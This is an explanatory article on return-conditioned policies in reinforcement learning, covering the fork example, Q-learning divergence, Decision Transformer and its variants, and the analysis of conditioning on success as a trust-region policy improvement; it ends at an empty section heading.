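# Return-conditioned policies: reinforcement learning as supervised learning, and where optimisation limits it

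## Background: policies, returns and learning from recorded behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with making a series of good decisions when the only guidance is a numerical score. A return-conditioned policy is one of the simpler approaches. It is a model that learns from records of past behaviour and the score each attempt earned, using ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs. The model learns to predict which action came next, given the situation and the score that followed. To use it, an operator specifies a high score and carries out the action the model predicts. The idea took its present form in 2019. It is appealing because it avoids much of the machinery that makes reinforcement learning hard to get working reliably, but it also gives up some of what that machinery can do.

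### States, actions, rewards and returns

Picture a small robot at a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, it collects 2 points and enters a second corridor, where the only way on costs it 2 points. If it turns right, it collects 1 point and the run ends. (The layout follows a toy environment in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, by Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), with one reward changed so that the two routes have different totals.)

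The robot's location is the *state*, the turn it makes is the *action*, and the points it gains or loses at each step are the *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so it is 0 for the left route and 1 for the right. The *return-to-go* is the sum from the present step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

At the fork, the return-to-go equals the return. In the second corridor it is −2, because the agent has already collected the 2 points from the left turn and only the toll remains.

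A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. We use the expected return because the policy and the world can both be random. Finding such a policy is hard because the larger immediate reward can lie on the worse route, as it does at the fork.

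Theorists assume that the state contains everything relevant about the past. Engineers arrange this by including recent history in the state or by using a network with memory. Many methods multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a little below 1. Discounting keeps long sums manageable but makes the policy somewhat short-sighted.

### Two usual routes to a good policy

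Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and then pick the best one. A *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. The *value function*, $V(s)$, is the expected return from following that policy from state $s$. The simplest way to learn Q-values is to fit a model to the recorded returns, which depend on what the agent did later in each episode. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that such a model therefore learns the values of the *behaviour policy*, whatever policy produced the data, rather than those of the best policy.

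Q-learning gets round this with a recursive target. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves its old estimate of $Q(s,a)$ some fraction of the way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum represents acting as well as possible from here on, regardless of what the recorded agent did next. Training an estimate towards a target that includes the model's own estimate for a later step is called *bootstrapping*, and methods that estimate values this way are called *dynamic programming methods*.

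In the fork example, suppose every estimate starts at zero, there is no discounting, and each update goes all the way to the target. The robot's first left turn sets the value of "left" to 2 + 0 = 2. Its next step sets the value of walking on through the second corridor to −2. A right turn in another episode sets "right" to 1. After one try of each route, the estimates therefore still favour left. When the robot turns left again, the target becomes 2 + (−2) = 0, and right now ranks higher. The effect of the toll moves back only one step per visit, which is slow in long episodes. But because Q-learning attaches values to states rather than whole episodes, it can join the good opening of one episode to the good ending of another, which researchers call *stitching*.

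Policy gradient methods leave the policy's choices to the policy itself and adjust it directly. The agent runs its current policy, observes what return-to-go followed each action, and shifts the network's weights in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{R}_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that came after them. There is a guarantee that this reaches at least a local optimum, even with deep networks. The trouble is noise and waste. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a chess program that plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses: the update makes every one of those opening moves less likely. And the formula holds only for data from the current policy, so the basic method throws its data away after each update. Statistical reweighting lets it reuse a batch for a few more updates, but doesn't stretch to a dataset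 that somebody else's policy produced.

That last case matters in practice because trial and error is easy in a video game but dangerous with a car, while logs of human driving are plentiful. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. Policy gradients need fresh data, so the natural candidate is Q-learning, which can in principle learn from data collected by any policy.

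### Why bootstrapping can diverge

In supervised learning, the targets stay fixed while the network trains. In Q-learning with a neural network, each target depends partly on the network's own output, so every update also moves the targets. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the network as "chasing its own tail". Q-learning with a full table of values still converges to the right answer, because changing one entry does not change the others. *Function approximation*, which replaces the table with a model of limited capacity, can prevent convergence because updating one state's value also changes the values of neighbouring states.

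The textbook name for the hazard is the *deadly triad*: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from another policy's data). van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate it with an old two-state example. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The model has a single weight $w$ and gives the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. Suppose the data contain only the step out of the first state. The target is then $\gamma \cdot 2w$, the current estimate is $w$, and each update changes the weight in proportion to

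$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

For any $\gamma$ above one half, the update pushes $w$ away from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a step size of 0.1, the weight grows by 8% per update, and so more than two-thousandfold after a hundred updates, even though every reward is zero. Data from the policy under evaluation would include enough visits to the second state to pull the weight back down.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often this happens outside toy problems. They trained 336 variants of the deep Q-network, the program that first made Q-learning with neural networks famous, on 57 Atari games, with three runs each. Their reward scale and discount meant that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, the estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. They often exceeded a million but usually came back down, and they did not grow without bound in any run. The most stable variants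 computed their targets from a *target network*, a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Larger networks, which the team had expected to behave more like tables, were less stable.

Murphy describes a later proof, from 2024, that bootstrapping with a neural network converges, even off-policy, if the last layer's weights stay bounded, the layer before it is wide enough, and the network normalises the last layer's inputs. So divergence is a risk that engineers manage rather than an inevitable result. The risk is still a standard part of teaching. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, presents the triad as the main explanation for divergent training, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists among the common pitfalls the assumption that methods that converge with tables will also converge with neural networks.

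Learning from a fixed dataset adds another problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a standard value-based agent on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative while its value estimates were enormous, and more data didn't fix this, so it was not ordinary overfitting. They attribute the failure to the maximum in the target, which is taken over all actions, including ones that appear nowhere near that state in the data. The network's value estimates for those actions are guesses. The maximum picks out guesses that are too high, and the update copies them into the values of earlier states. An agent that can act would try the overrated action, get a lower return than predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't.

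The errors also add up. In their analysis, the error after each round is at most the new error from that round plus $\gamma$ times the worst error from the round before. If the new error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the total can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Value-based methods for offline data therefore try to limit these errors. Some restrict the policy to actions in the data, and others lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the value-based method most often compared with return-conditioned policies, is of the second kind.

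### Behaviour cloning

A much cruder way to use recorded behaviour is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores reward. It is supervised learning, with fixed labels and no bootstrapping, and it can work very well when the records come from an expert.

It treats good and bad records alike, though. Suppose ten episodes start at the fork, and in eight of them the robot turned left. A perfect clone turns left 80% of the time and earns 0.2 points on average, the same as the behaviour policy. More data would only bring a clone closer to that policy. In practice a clone can do worse than the behaviour policy, because small mistakes compound. Jaeger and Geiger describe a network that learns to drive from experts who always keep near the middle of the lane. When the car drifts a little, the network receives a view that no expert recorded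 and makes a worse prediction, so the car drifts further.

One fix is to clone only the best episodes, such as the top 10% by return. This is called *filtered behaviour cloning*, or top-% behaviour cloning. It is competitive, but it discards most of the data and requires choosing the percentage.

### Making the return an input

Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich's 2004 answer to whether a reinforcement learning problem can be turned wholly into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this." This is because supervised learning requires the right action to be given, while a reward is only an evaluation of the action the agent took.

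Return-conditioned policies avoid this problem by taking a state and a return and predicting the action, whereas a Q-function takes a state and an action and predicts the return. Every recorded action is then a correct label for the return that followed it, even in a mediocre episode. At the fork, the model learns from the ten episodes that a return of 0 goes with turning left and a return of 1 with turning right. When given a return of 1, it turns right every time, although only two of the ten episodes went that way.

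With so few states, one could do this by counting, and Srivastava and colleagues first define their model that way. They take the past segments that started in a given state and earned a given return over a given number of steps, and compute the share that began with each action. Counting fails when no record matches the request, such as a return of 5 from the fork, which nobody ever scored. A network asked for 5 will still produce an action, but how good that action is depends on how the network generalises.

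These methods are called *return-conditioned supervised learning* (RCSL). Because the return is the sum of the logged rewards, the training target stays fixed and discounting is unnecessary. However, the training objective does not include maximising the return. The model learns to match a requested return, so the operator has to know what return to request.

The idea appeared twice in December 2019. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed a network that takes commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and learns from its own history which actions fulfilled them. Any stretch of past experience can serve as an example of the command it happened to satisfy, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples. Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng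 and Levine, 2019) independently proposed nearly the same method and observed that poor episodes are ideal supervision for matching their own returns. One of the method's two versions conditions on the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Computing the advantage requires fitting a value function, so even these early methods had not entirely abandoned value estimation. All of these systems gathered new episodes as they learned.

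Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets using a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Decision Transformer (DT) reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions and predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Most later work on return-conditioned policies builds on it.

### The benchmarks

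Four sets of tasks recur in the experiments. D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its *locomotion* tasks ask simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) to run forward, with reward at every step. Each comes with data of differing quality, which Chen and colleagues describe as follows:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Medium | 1 million steps from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert |
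| Medium-replay | everything an agent recorded while training up to that medium level, roughly 25,000 to 400,000 steps |
| Medium-expert | 1 million medium steps joined to 1 million expert steps |

D4RL reports a *normalised score*, on which 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is an expert:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

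*AntMaze*, also part of D4RL, puts a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and gives it one point only when it reaches the goal. The normalised score is in effect the percentage of attempts that succeed. Many of the recorded episodes don't run from the test's starting point to its goal, so a method has to stitch pieces of them together, which makes AntMaze much harder than the locomotion tasks.

*Robomimic* covers manipulation tasks for simulated robot arms, such as lifting a cube or fitting a nut over a peg. Much of its data comes from skilled and unskilled people operating the arms by remote control. The usual measure is again the success rate.

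The *Atari* experiments use recordings of a deep Q-network learning to play old video games from the screen image. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of these recordings, or 500,000 of 50 million steps. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional human player, so 100 on Atari doesn't mean the same as 100 on D4RL. Much of the work on return-conditioned policies predates newer offline suites such as OGBench and D5RL.

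## How a return-conditioned policy is trained and run

Training starts by labelling each recorded step with its return-to-go. If an episode lasts three steps and earns rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the labels are 3, 2 and 2. Each label is that step's reward plus the next step's label, so a single backward pass through the episode computes them all. Researchers call this *hindsight relabelling* because the labels come from what happened afterwards, not from a goal set in advance.

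The episode now provides three training examples, one for each recorded action. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, every step of an episode has the same label.

### The loss

The network outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the actions in the data:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat{R}_t)$$

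If the network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. With enough data and a large enough network, the predicted probability of each action approaches how often the behaviour policy chose it in that state, in the recorded cases where the policy went on to earn that return.

```
# label the records
for each recorded episode of length T:
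    R[T] = r[T]
    for t = T-1 down to 1:
        R[t] = r[t] + R[t+1]

# train
repeat:
    draw a batch of (s[t], R[t], a[t])
    loss = -mean( log pi(a[t] | s[t], R[t]) )
    adjust the weights to reduce the loss
```

Some actions are continuous, like the torque on a robot's joint. The network can then output the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution, and the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action becomes

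$$\frac{(a_t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \text{constant}$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, training minimises only the squared error. The original Decision Transformer is trained this way. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) describes it as a deterministic policy, meaning that it outputs one action and no spread.

If half the matching records steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the single prediction that minimises squared error is the average, which steers straight into the obstacle. Dividing the action range into bins and predicting a probability for each bin avoids this. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), a study of which parts of these methods are essential, compared bins with a normal distribution on a set of goal-reaching tasks with few action dimensions, and the bins did as well or better.

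### The run-time loop

To run the policy, an operator chooses a target return and the program subtracts each reward from it as the episode proceeds.

```
g = target return
s = starting state
until the episode ends:
    draw an action a from pi( . | s, g)
    carry out a; observe reward r and new state s
    g = g - r
```

Subtracting each reward from the request keeps the input consistent with the training labels. At the fork in the corridor from the previous section, if the operator requests 0, the robot turns left and earns 2 points, so the request falls to −2, which is the label the second corridor has in the records. Without the subtraction, the robot would enter the second corridor with a request for 0, a return that no recorded episode earned from there.

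Penalties raise the requested return and can push it beyond what is possible from any state. For example, if the request is 200 and the program then incurs a penalty of 100, the request at the next step is 300. Srivastava and colleagues had this problem in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and capped the request at an estimate of the highest return the game allows.

Implementations also differ in how they pick the action. Srivastava and colleagues sampled from the predicted distribution while their agents gathered experience. When evaluating agents with continuous actions, they took the most probable action instead.

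Choosing the target return is difficult, and some later methods set it automatically. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two of them. Autotuned Decision Transformer derives the target from learned value functions. Reinformer trains a network to predict it with expectile regression, which can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, so that the predictions fall near the highest returns in the data.

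The policy is not guaranteed to earn the return the operator requests. Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and found that the achieved return tracked it closely on every task, almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. In later tests, reported in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran Decision Transformer and several of its successors for 30 episodes at each of a series of targets. They found large gaps between the target and the achieved return, and on HalfCheetah the return hardly changed with the target.

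Emmons and colleagues got an intermediate result with their own network on Walker's medium-expert data. Whatever return they requested, the network earned close to the level of one of the two policies that had produced the data. When they requested 100 it earned about 70, and when they requested 110 it earned about 105. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chen and colleagues ran their locomotion test on medium-replay data, which contain episodes at many levels of skill. The return input often gives much coarser control than one would expect from the loop.

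### Other commands

The same recipe works with other inputs, provided that a program can compute them from the records.

Srivastava and colleagues use two numbers, a desired return and a desired *horizon*, the number of steps in which to earn it. The horizon can matter, as in their original version of the corridor example, where the toll in the second corridor is 1 instead of 2. Both routes then total 1 point, so a request for 1 point doesn't determine which way to turn. Adding a horizon of one step means turning right, while two steps means turning left. At run time, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and 1 from the horizon after each step, keeping the horizon at 1 or more.

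In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues trained only on segments that run to the end of the episode. This excludes most of the possible examples, but it suits tasks where only the total return matters, and it leaves the network fewer kinds of command to learn.

Emmons and colleagues condition on the average reward over the remaining steps:

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H - t + 1} \sum_{t' = t}^{H} r_{t'}$$

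Here $H$ is the maximum episode length, even for episodes that ended early. Suppose $H$ is 10 and a simulated walker earns 2 points at step 6, 2 points at step 7 and then falls over. The label at step 6 is 4 points divided by the five steps from 6 to 10, or 0.8. Dividing by the two steps it survived would give 2, the same label as a walker that earned 2 points at every step to the end. Emmons and colleagues report that using the fixed length was important. Their network joins the state and the average into one vector and passes it through two hidden layers of 1,024 units, with no memory of earlier steps.

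A goal can replace the return. Each step is then labelled with a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, which Emmons and colleagues draw at random from all the later states. A run that ended in the wrong corner of a maze is a correct example of how to get to that corner. To use the policy, the operator supplies the place to reach. On AntMaze this version averaged 53.5, against 25.6 for the same network conditioned on average reward. The comparison isn't quite even, because choosing a goal requires knowing what the reward is for, and a method that receives only reward numbers doesn't have that information.

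A command can also specify whether the return should be less than, exactly or more than a given value. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) adds an input for this. An episode that earned 5 is a valid example of both "more than 3" and "less than 8", and the comparison values come from other episodes drawn at random. One test used six levers, where lever $i$ always gives $i$ points. The policy pulled lever $i$ for "exactly $i$", mostly the best lever for "more than $i$", and mostly lever $i-1$ for "less than $i$".

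Asking for "more than" a stated return does not always get the maximum. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns a point for each step, "more than" gave returns only slightly above the stated number, while "less than" gave returns far below it. Ashley and colleagues attribute the difference from the lever task to the mix of training examples. The lever agent kept only its last 100 episodes, which filled up with high returns, while the CartPole agent kept all of its episodes. Many outcomes satisfy "more than 3", and the network imitates whichever of them is most common in its data.

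With an empty command, training reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) uses this to treat imitation and reinforcement learning as one method with different inputs. The researchers trained a single architecture on CartPole in five settings. For imitation they used five perfect episodes with the reward and return inputs switched off, and for offline learning they used the worst 1,000 episodes of an earlier agent. The architecture learned in every setting, though the paper acknowledges that specialised algorithms may do better.

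### Decision Transformer

Decision Transformer keeps the return-to-go labels, the loss and the run-time loop, but its network reads a stretch of history. Each time step becomes three *tokens*, the units a transformer processes. The return-to-go comes first, then the state, then the action, and the next step's three tokens follow in the same order.

Chen and colleagues feed in returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because the action should depend on the reward still to come.

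Separate linear layers turn the return, the state and the action into vectors of 128 numbers, which the model then normalises. For Atari, a small convolutional network encodes the screen image instead of a linear layer. The model also adds the same learned time-step vector to all three tokens of a step, whereas a language model would normally give each token its own position.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, every token computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

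$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the products $q_i \cdot k_j$, so tokens whose keys match the query get more weight. The condition $j \le i$ is the *causal mask*, which hides everything later in the sequence. The output at a state token can therefore depend on the current return-to-go and all the earlier tokens, but not on the next action.

A final linear layer, the *action head*, turns that output into the predicted action. The mask prevents the network from copying the answer from the next token, so a 20-step segment gives 20 separate predictions at once, and the loss is the average of their errors. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance.

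The number of steps the model reads is the *context length*, $K$. At run time the program appends each new action, reduced return and state to the sequence, and drops whatever is more than $K$ steps old. Chen and colleagues used these settings:

| | Locomotion | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 6 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 8 |
| Vector width | 128 | 128 |
| Context length | 20 steps (60 tokens) | 30 steps (90 tokens); 50 for Pong |
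| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Training | 100,000 updates | at most 5 passes through the data |

These networks are tiny by the standards of language models. In the usual layout, the locomotion version has fewer than a million weights, fewer than Emmons and colleagues' two-layer network. Sizes vary between implementations, and Tian and Chen (2025), in *Unified token representations for sequential decision models*, report 2.63 million weights for the one they trained on Hopper. Chen and colleagues still found that larger networks than is usual in reinforcement learning helped, because the network has to represent behaviour at every level of return and not just one policy.

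They also tested whether the history is useful by retraining with $K = 1$ on Atari. The score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, and barely changed on Qbert. In theory the current state should be enough, since it already includes several recent frames. They guess that the history helps the network identify which policy produced the actions. This is plausible here because the data come from a deep Q-network at many stages of its training.

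### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with the task of reaching a goal node in a random 20-node graph in as few steps as possible. The reward is −1 at every node except the goal, where it is 0, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no expert examples.

Here the model generates its own returns-to-go. At each node it predicts the probability of each return, and the program multiplies it by a preference for short paths, which is proportional to $(11-k)^{10}$ for a path of $k$ steps.

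Suppose a smaller graph has two recorded walks, A → B → D → E → goal and C → B → goal. A appears only once, with a return-to-go of −4 and a move to B. B appears twice, with −3 when the next move is to D and −1 when it is to the goal. Suppose the network gives these two returns probabilities of 80% and 20%. The preference for the one-step path is $(10/8)^{10} \approx 9.3$ times that for the three-step path, so −1 now outweighs −3 by more than two to one. The model then moves from B to the goal, which stitches the two walks into a two-step path from A that neither walk contains.

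The standard run-time loop would not find it. If an operator requests −4 at A, the request becomes −3 at B, which leads to D and the longer route. A request for −2 at A matches no record from A, so the network would have to extrapolate. Stitching works in the puzzle because the model chooses a new return at every node, which Chen and colleagues did not do in their other experiments.

The model's predictions also depend on its earlier tokens, and in the records a −4 at one node is always followed by a −3 at the next. A network that fitted these sequences perfectly would give −1 zero probability at B, and a preference for higher returns would not change that. The model can generate the new path only because it generalises slightly beyond the recorded sequences. In the experiment, the generated paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones, and 15.8% of them did not appear within any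 recorded walk.

### Only the latest return-to-go matters

In the puzzle, the old −4 in the context was at best useless. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that, in general, only the latest return-to-go should affect the prediction, given the observations and actions.

The argument takes two steps. First, the difference between neighbouring returns-to-go is a reward. The sequence 3, 2, 2 therefore contains the same information as the latest value, 2, together with the past rewards, 1 and 0. Second, those past rewards don't help the agent decide. If the agent observes the full state, nothing earlier matters. If it observes only part of the state, the best it can do is keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and the standard formula for updating the belief uses observations and actions but not rewards. So, writing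 $h_t$ for all the observations and past actions in the context,

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t, \hat{R}_{t-K+1}, \dots, \hat{R}_t) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \hat{R}_t)$$

The argument fails when rewards contain information that the observations don't. A robot, for instance, might be able to tell that it is on a slippery floor only because its score is falling. Wang and colleagues add that rewards can help in practice even when they are redundant in theory, for example when two states look almost identical but have very different rewards. In such cases they would add the reward to the observation rather than give it its own token.

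Their redesign, Decoupled DT, removes the returns from the transformer's input. The transformer reads only observations and actions, two tokens per step. The return-to-go enters at the end, just before the action head, through *adaptive layer normalisation*. This standardises the output vector $x$ to mean zero and unit variance, then scales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the return:

$$\gamma(\hat{R}_t) \odot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)} + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

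A single linear layer computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the loss and the run-time loop stay as they were.

Wang and colleagues also tested a more modest change. They kept the original architecture and altered the mask so that the network could not read any return-to-go except the latest. The table averages their normalised D4RL scores over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets:

| | DT | DT with old returns masked | Decoupled DT |
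|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 86.1 | 86.5 | 101.0 |
| Walker | 83.3 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 55.6 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| All nine datasets | 75.0 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Masking the old returns changed almost nothing, as the theory predicts for redundant information. The redundancy therefore did little harm by itself, although Wang and colleagues present it as a cause of Decision Transformer's weaker scores. Most of the 10% gain must come from the rest of the redesign, either from the shorter sequence or from the more direct way the return reaches the action head. Hopper accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the Hopper medium dataset alone, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4, accounts for almost half.

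On a version of the puzzle game 2048, where success depends partly on luck and the only reward comes for making a 128 tile, all three networks scored 0.93. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, Decoupled DT concentrates its attention on recent steps, as it should when the current state is sufficient, while the original DT's attention is more scattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the gain, but their attention maps don't establish that the attention pattern caused it.

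The shorter input also saves computation. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so using two tokens per step instead of three cuts it by more than half. Tian and Chen merge the return, the state and the previous action into a single token. On Hopper this reduced the arithmetic by 67%, but training time fell by only about 6%, because a modern graphics processor already handles such a small network mostly in parallel. Their method scored higher than Decision Transformer on most of the locomotion datasets and had mixed results on the two AntMaze datasets they tried.

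## What conditioning on a high return computes

With infinite data and a perfect fit, the network outputs how often each action was taken among the recorded cases that earned the requested return. Bayes' rule gives a formula for this frequency that shows how far the method can improve on its data.

### The behaviour policy, reweighted

Write $\beta(a \mid s)$ for the behaviour policy and $g$ for the requested return-to-go. Let $P(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability of earning $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. $P(g \mid s)$ is the same probability before the action is known. The perfectly fitted policy is

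$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{P(a, g \mid s)}{P(g \mid s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe this as reweighting the behaviour policy. Conditioning multiplies each action's old probability by how much likelier the requested return is after that action than on average. If the model takes past steps as input, as Decision Transformer does, the formula is the same, but $s$ stands for the whole history.

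Suppose that the records contain 100 visits to a junction with three exits, and that 20 of those visits led to a return of 10:

| Exit | Share of visits, $\beta$ | Chance of a return of 10 | Share when asked for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 10% | 35% |
| Straight | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Right | 10% | 50% | 25% |

The right exit gives the best chance of a return of 10, but the policy takes it only a quarter of the time. It takes the left exit, the worst of the three, more often than the right, because the behaviour policy went left so often. A method that maximised the chance of a return of 10 would always go right.

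Conditioning can't raise the probability of an action that the behaviour policy never took, however good the action is. If every action is equally likely to lead to $g$, conditioning leaves the policy unchanged. If the behaviour policy never earned $g$ from a state, the formula divides by zero and the conditioned policy is undefined there.

The formula contains the probability of one particular return, $P(g \mid s,a)$, rather than a Q-value, which averages over all possible returns. An action can therefore be the most likely to earn $g$ and still have a low average return.

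### Matching a return and maximising it

Chen and colleagues wrote that Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions". This is true under certain conditions, and the formula shows which.

Suppose that the world is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Earning $g$ after an action with reward $r$ is then the same event as earning $g - r$ from the next state. The run-time loop subtracts $r$ from the request, so the numerator at one step cancels the denominator at the next. Over a whole episode from the first state $s_1$, every fraction cancels except the first denominator, and the probability of an action sequence is

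$$\frac{\beta(a_1 \mid s_1)\,\beta(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots\beta(a_T \mid s_T)}{P(g \mid s_1)} \quad\text{if the sequence earns } g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The policy therefore always earns exactly the return the operator requests, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes earned it. If the operator requests the best possible return, the policy is optimal, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove as a corollary of their main theorem. But the operator has to supply that return, and requesting a mediocre one would produce a mediocre policy just as reliably.

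In a random environment the cancellation fails, because a high return may have come from luck that the policy can't reproduce. The policy only becomes more likely than the behaviour policy to earn the requested return, by an amount that can be expressed exactly.

### The optimisation problem behind success conditioning

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies episodes that end in either success or failure. The return is 1 or 0, so the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is simply the probability of success after an action and $V(s)$ is the probability of success from a state, both under the behaviour policy. Requesting success gives the policy

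$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The same analysis covers any requested return $g$ if "success" means earning exactly $g$. The guarantees then apply to the chance of earning $g$, not to the average return.

Russo asks what optimisation problem, if any, this policy solves. When a new policy replaces the behaviour policy, the change in its success rate has two parts. One part is how much better its actions are in the states that the behaviour policy visits:

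$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ per episode, and $Q - V$ is the action's advantage. The other part arises because the new policy visits different states, and it is hard to estimate from old data. *Trust-region* methods, such as the widely used TRPO and its approximation PPO, therefore maximise $L$ while limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one, and the engineer has to choose that limit.

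Russo measures the distance with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

He then defines the *action-influence* of a state as the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the Q-values to their mean, with actions drawn from the behaviour policy:

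$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions succeed equally often. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the outcome.

The theorem is that $\pi_+$ exactly solves a trust-region problem:

$$\max_\pi L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\, \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) \;\le\; \sum_s d_+(s)\, I(s)$$

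where $d_+(s)$ is the average number of visits to $s$ in successful episodes. Nobody sets the limit on the right. It follows from the data.

An identity holds at every state as well:

$$\frac{\text{average advantage of } \pi_+}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \beta) = I(s)$$

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are equal. At the junction, where success means a return of 10, the chance of success rises from 20% to 32% if the behaviour policy takes over after the exit, a relative improvement of 0.6. The size of the policy change, measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two columns of shares, is also 0.6. So is the action-influence, which is the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean for the success rates of 10%, 40% and 50%.

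The proof is short. For each action, let $x = \pi/\beta - 1$ be the relative change in its probability, and let $y = (Q - V)/V$ be its relative advantage. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is the average of $xy$, and the constraint is that the average of $x^2$ may not exceed the average of $y^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $xy$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\text{average of } x^2}\;\sqrt{\text{average of } y^2} \;\le\; \text{average of } y^2$$

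Setting $x = y$ reaches this maximum. The formula for $\pi_+$ gives $x = y$, since $\pi_+/\beta - 1 = Q/V - 1 = y$. The averages of $xy$, $x^2$ and $y^2$ are then equal, which is the identity.

The true gain is at least as large as the identity gives, because the policy also improves at later states. From any state, the success rate rises by a relative amount of at least $I(s)$, so exact success conditioning cannot lower it.

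Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already derived the same update formula in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, for a method that imitates past actions in proportion to the returns that followed them. They also proved that a state's value strictly rises whenever the Q-values of the actions taken there vary. Russo adds the size of the rise and identifies the optimisation problem.

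### How large the step is

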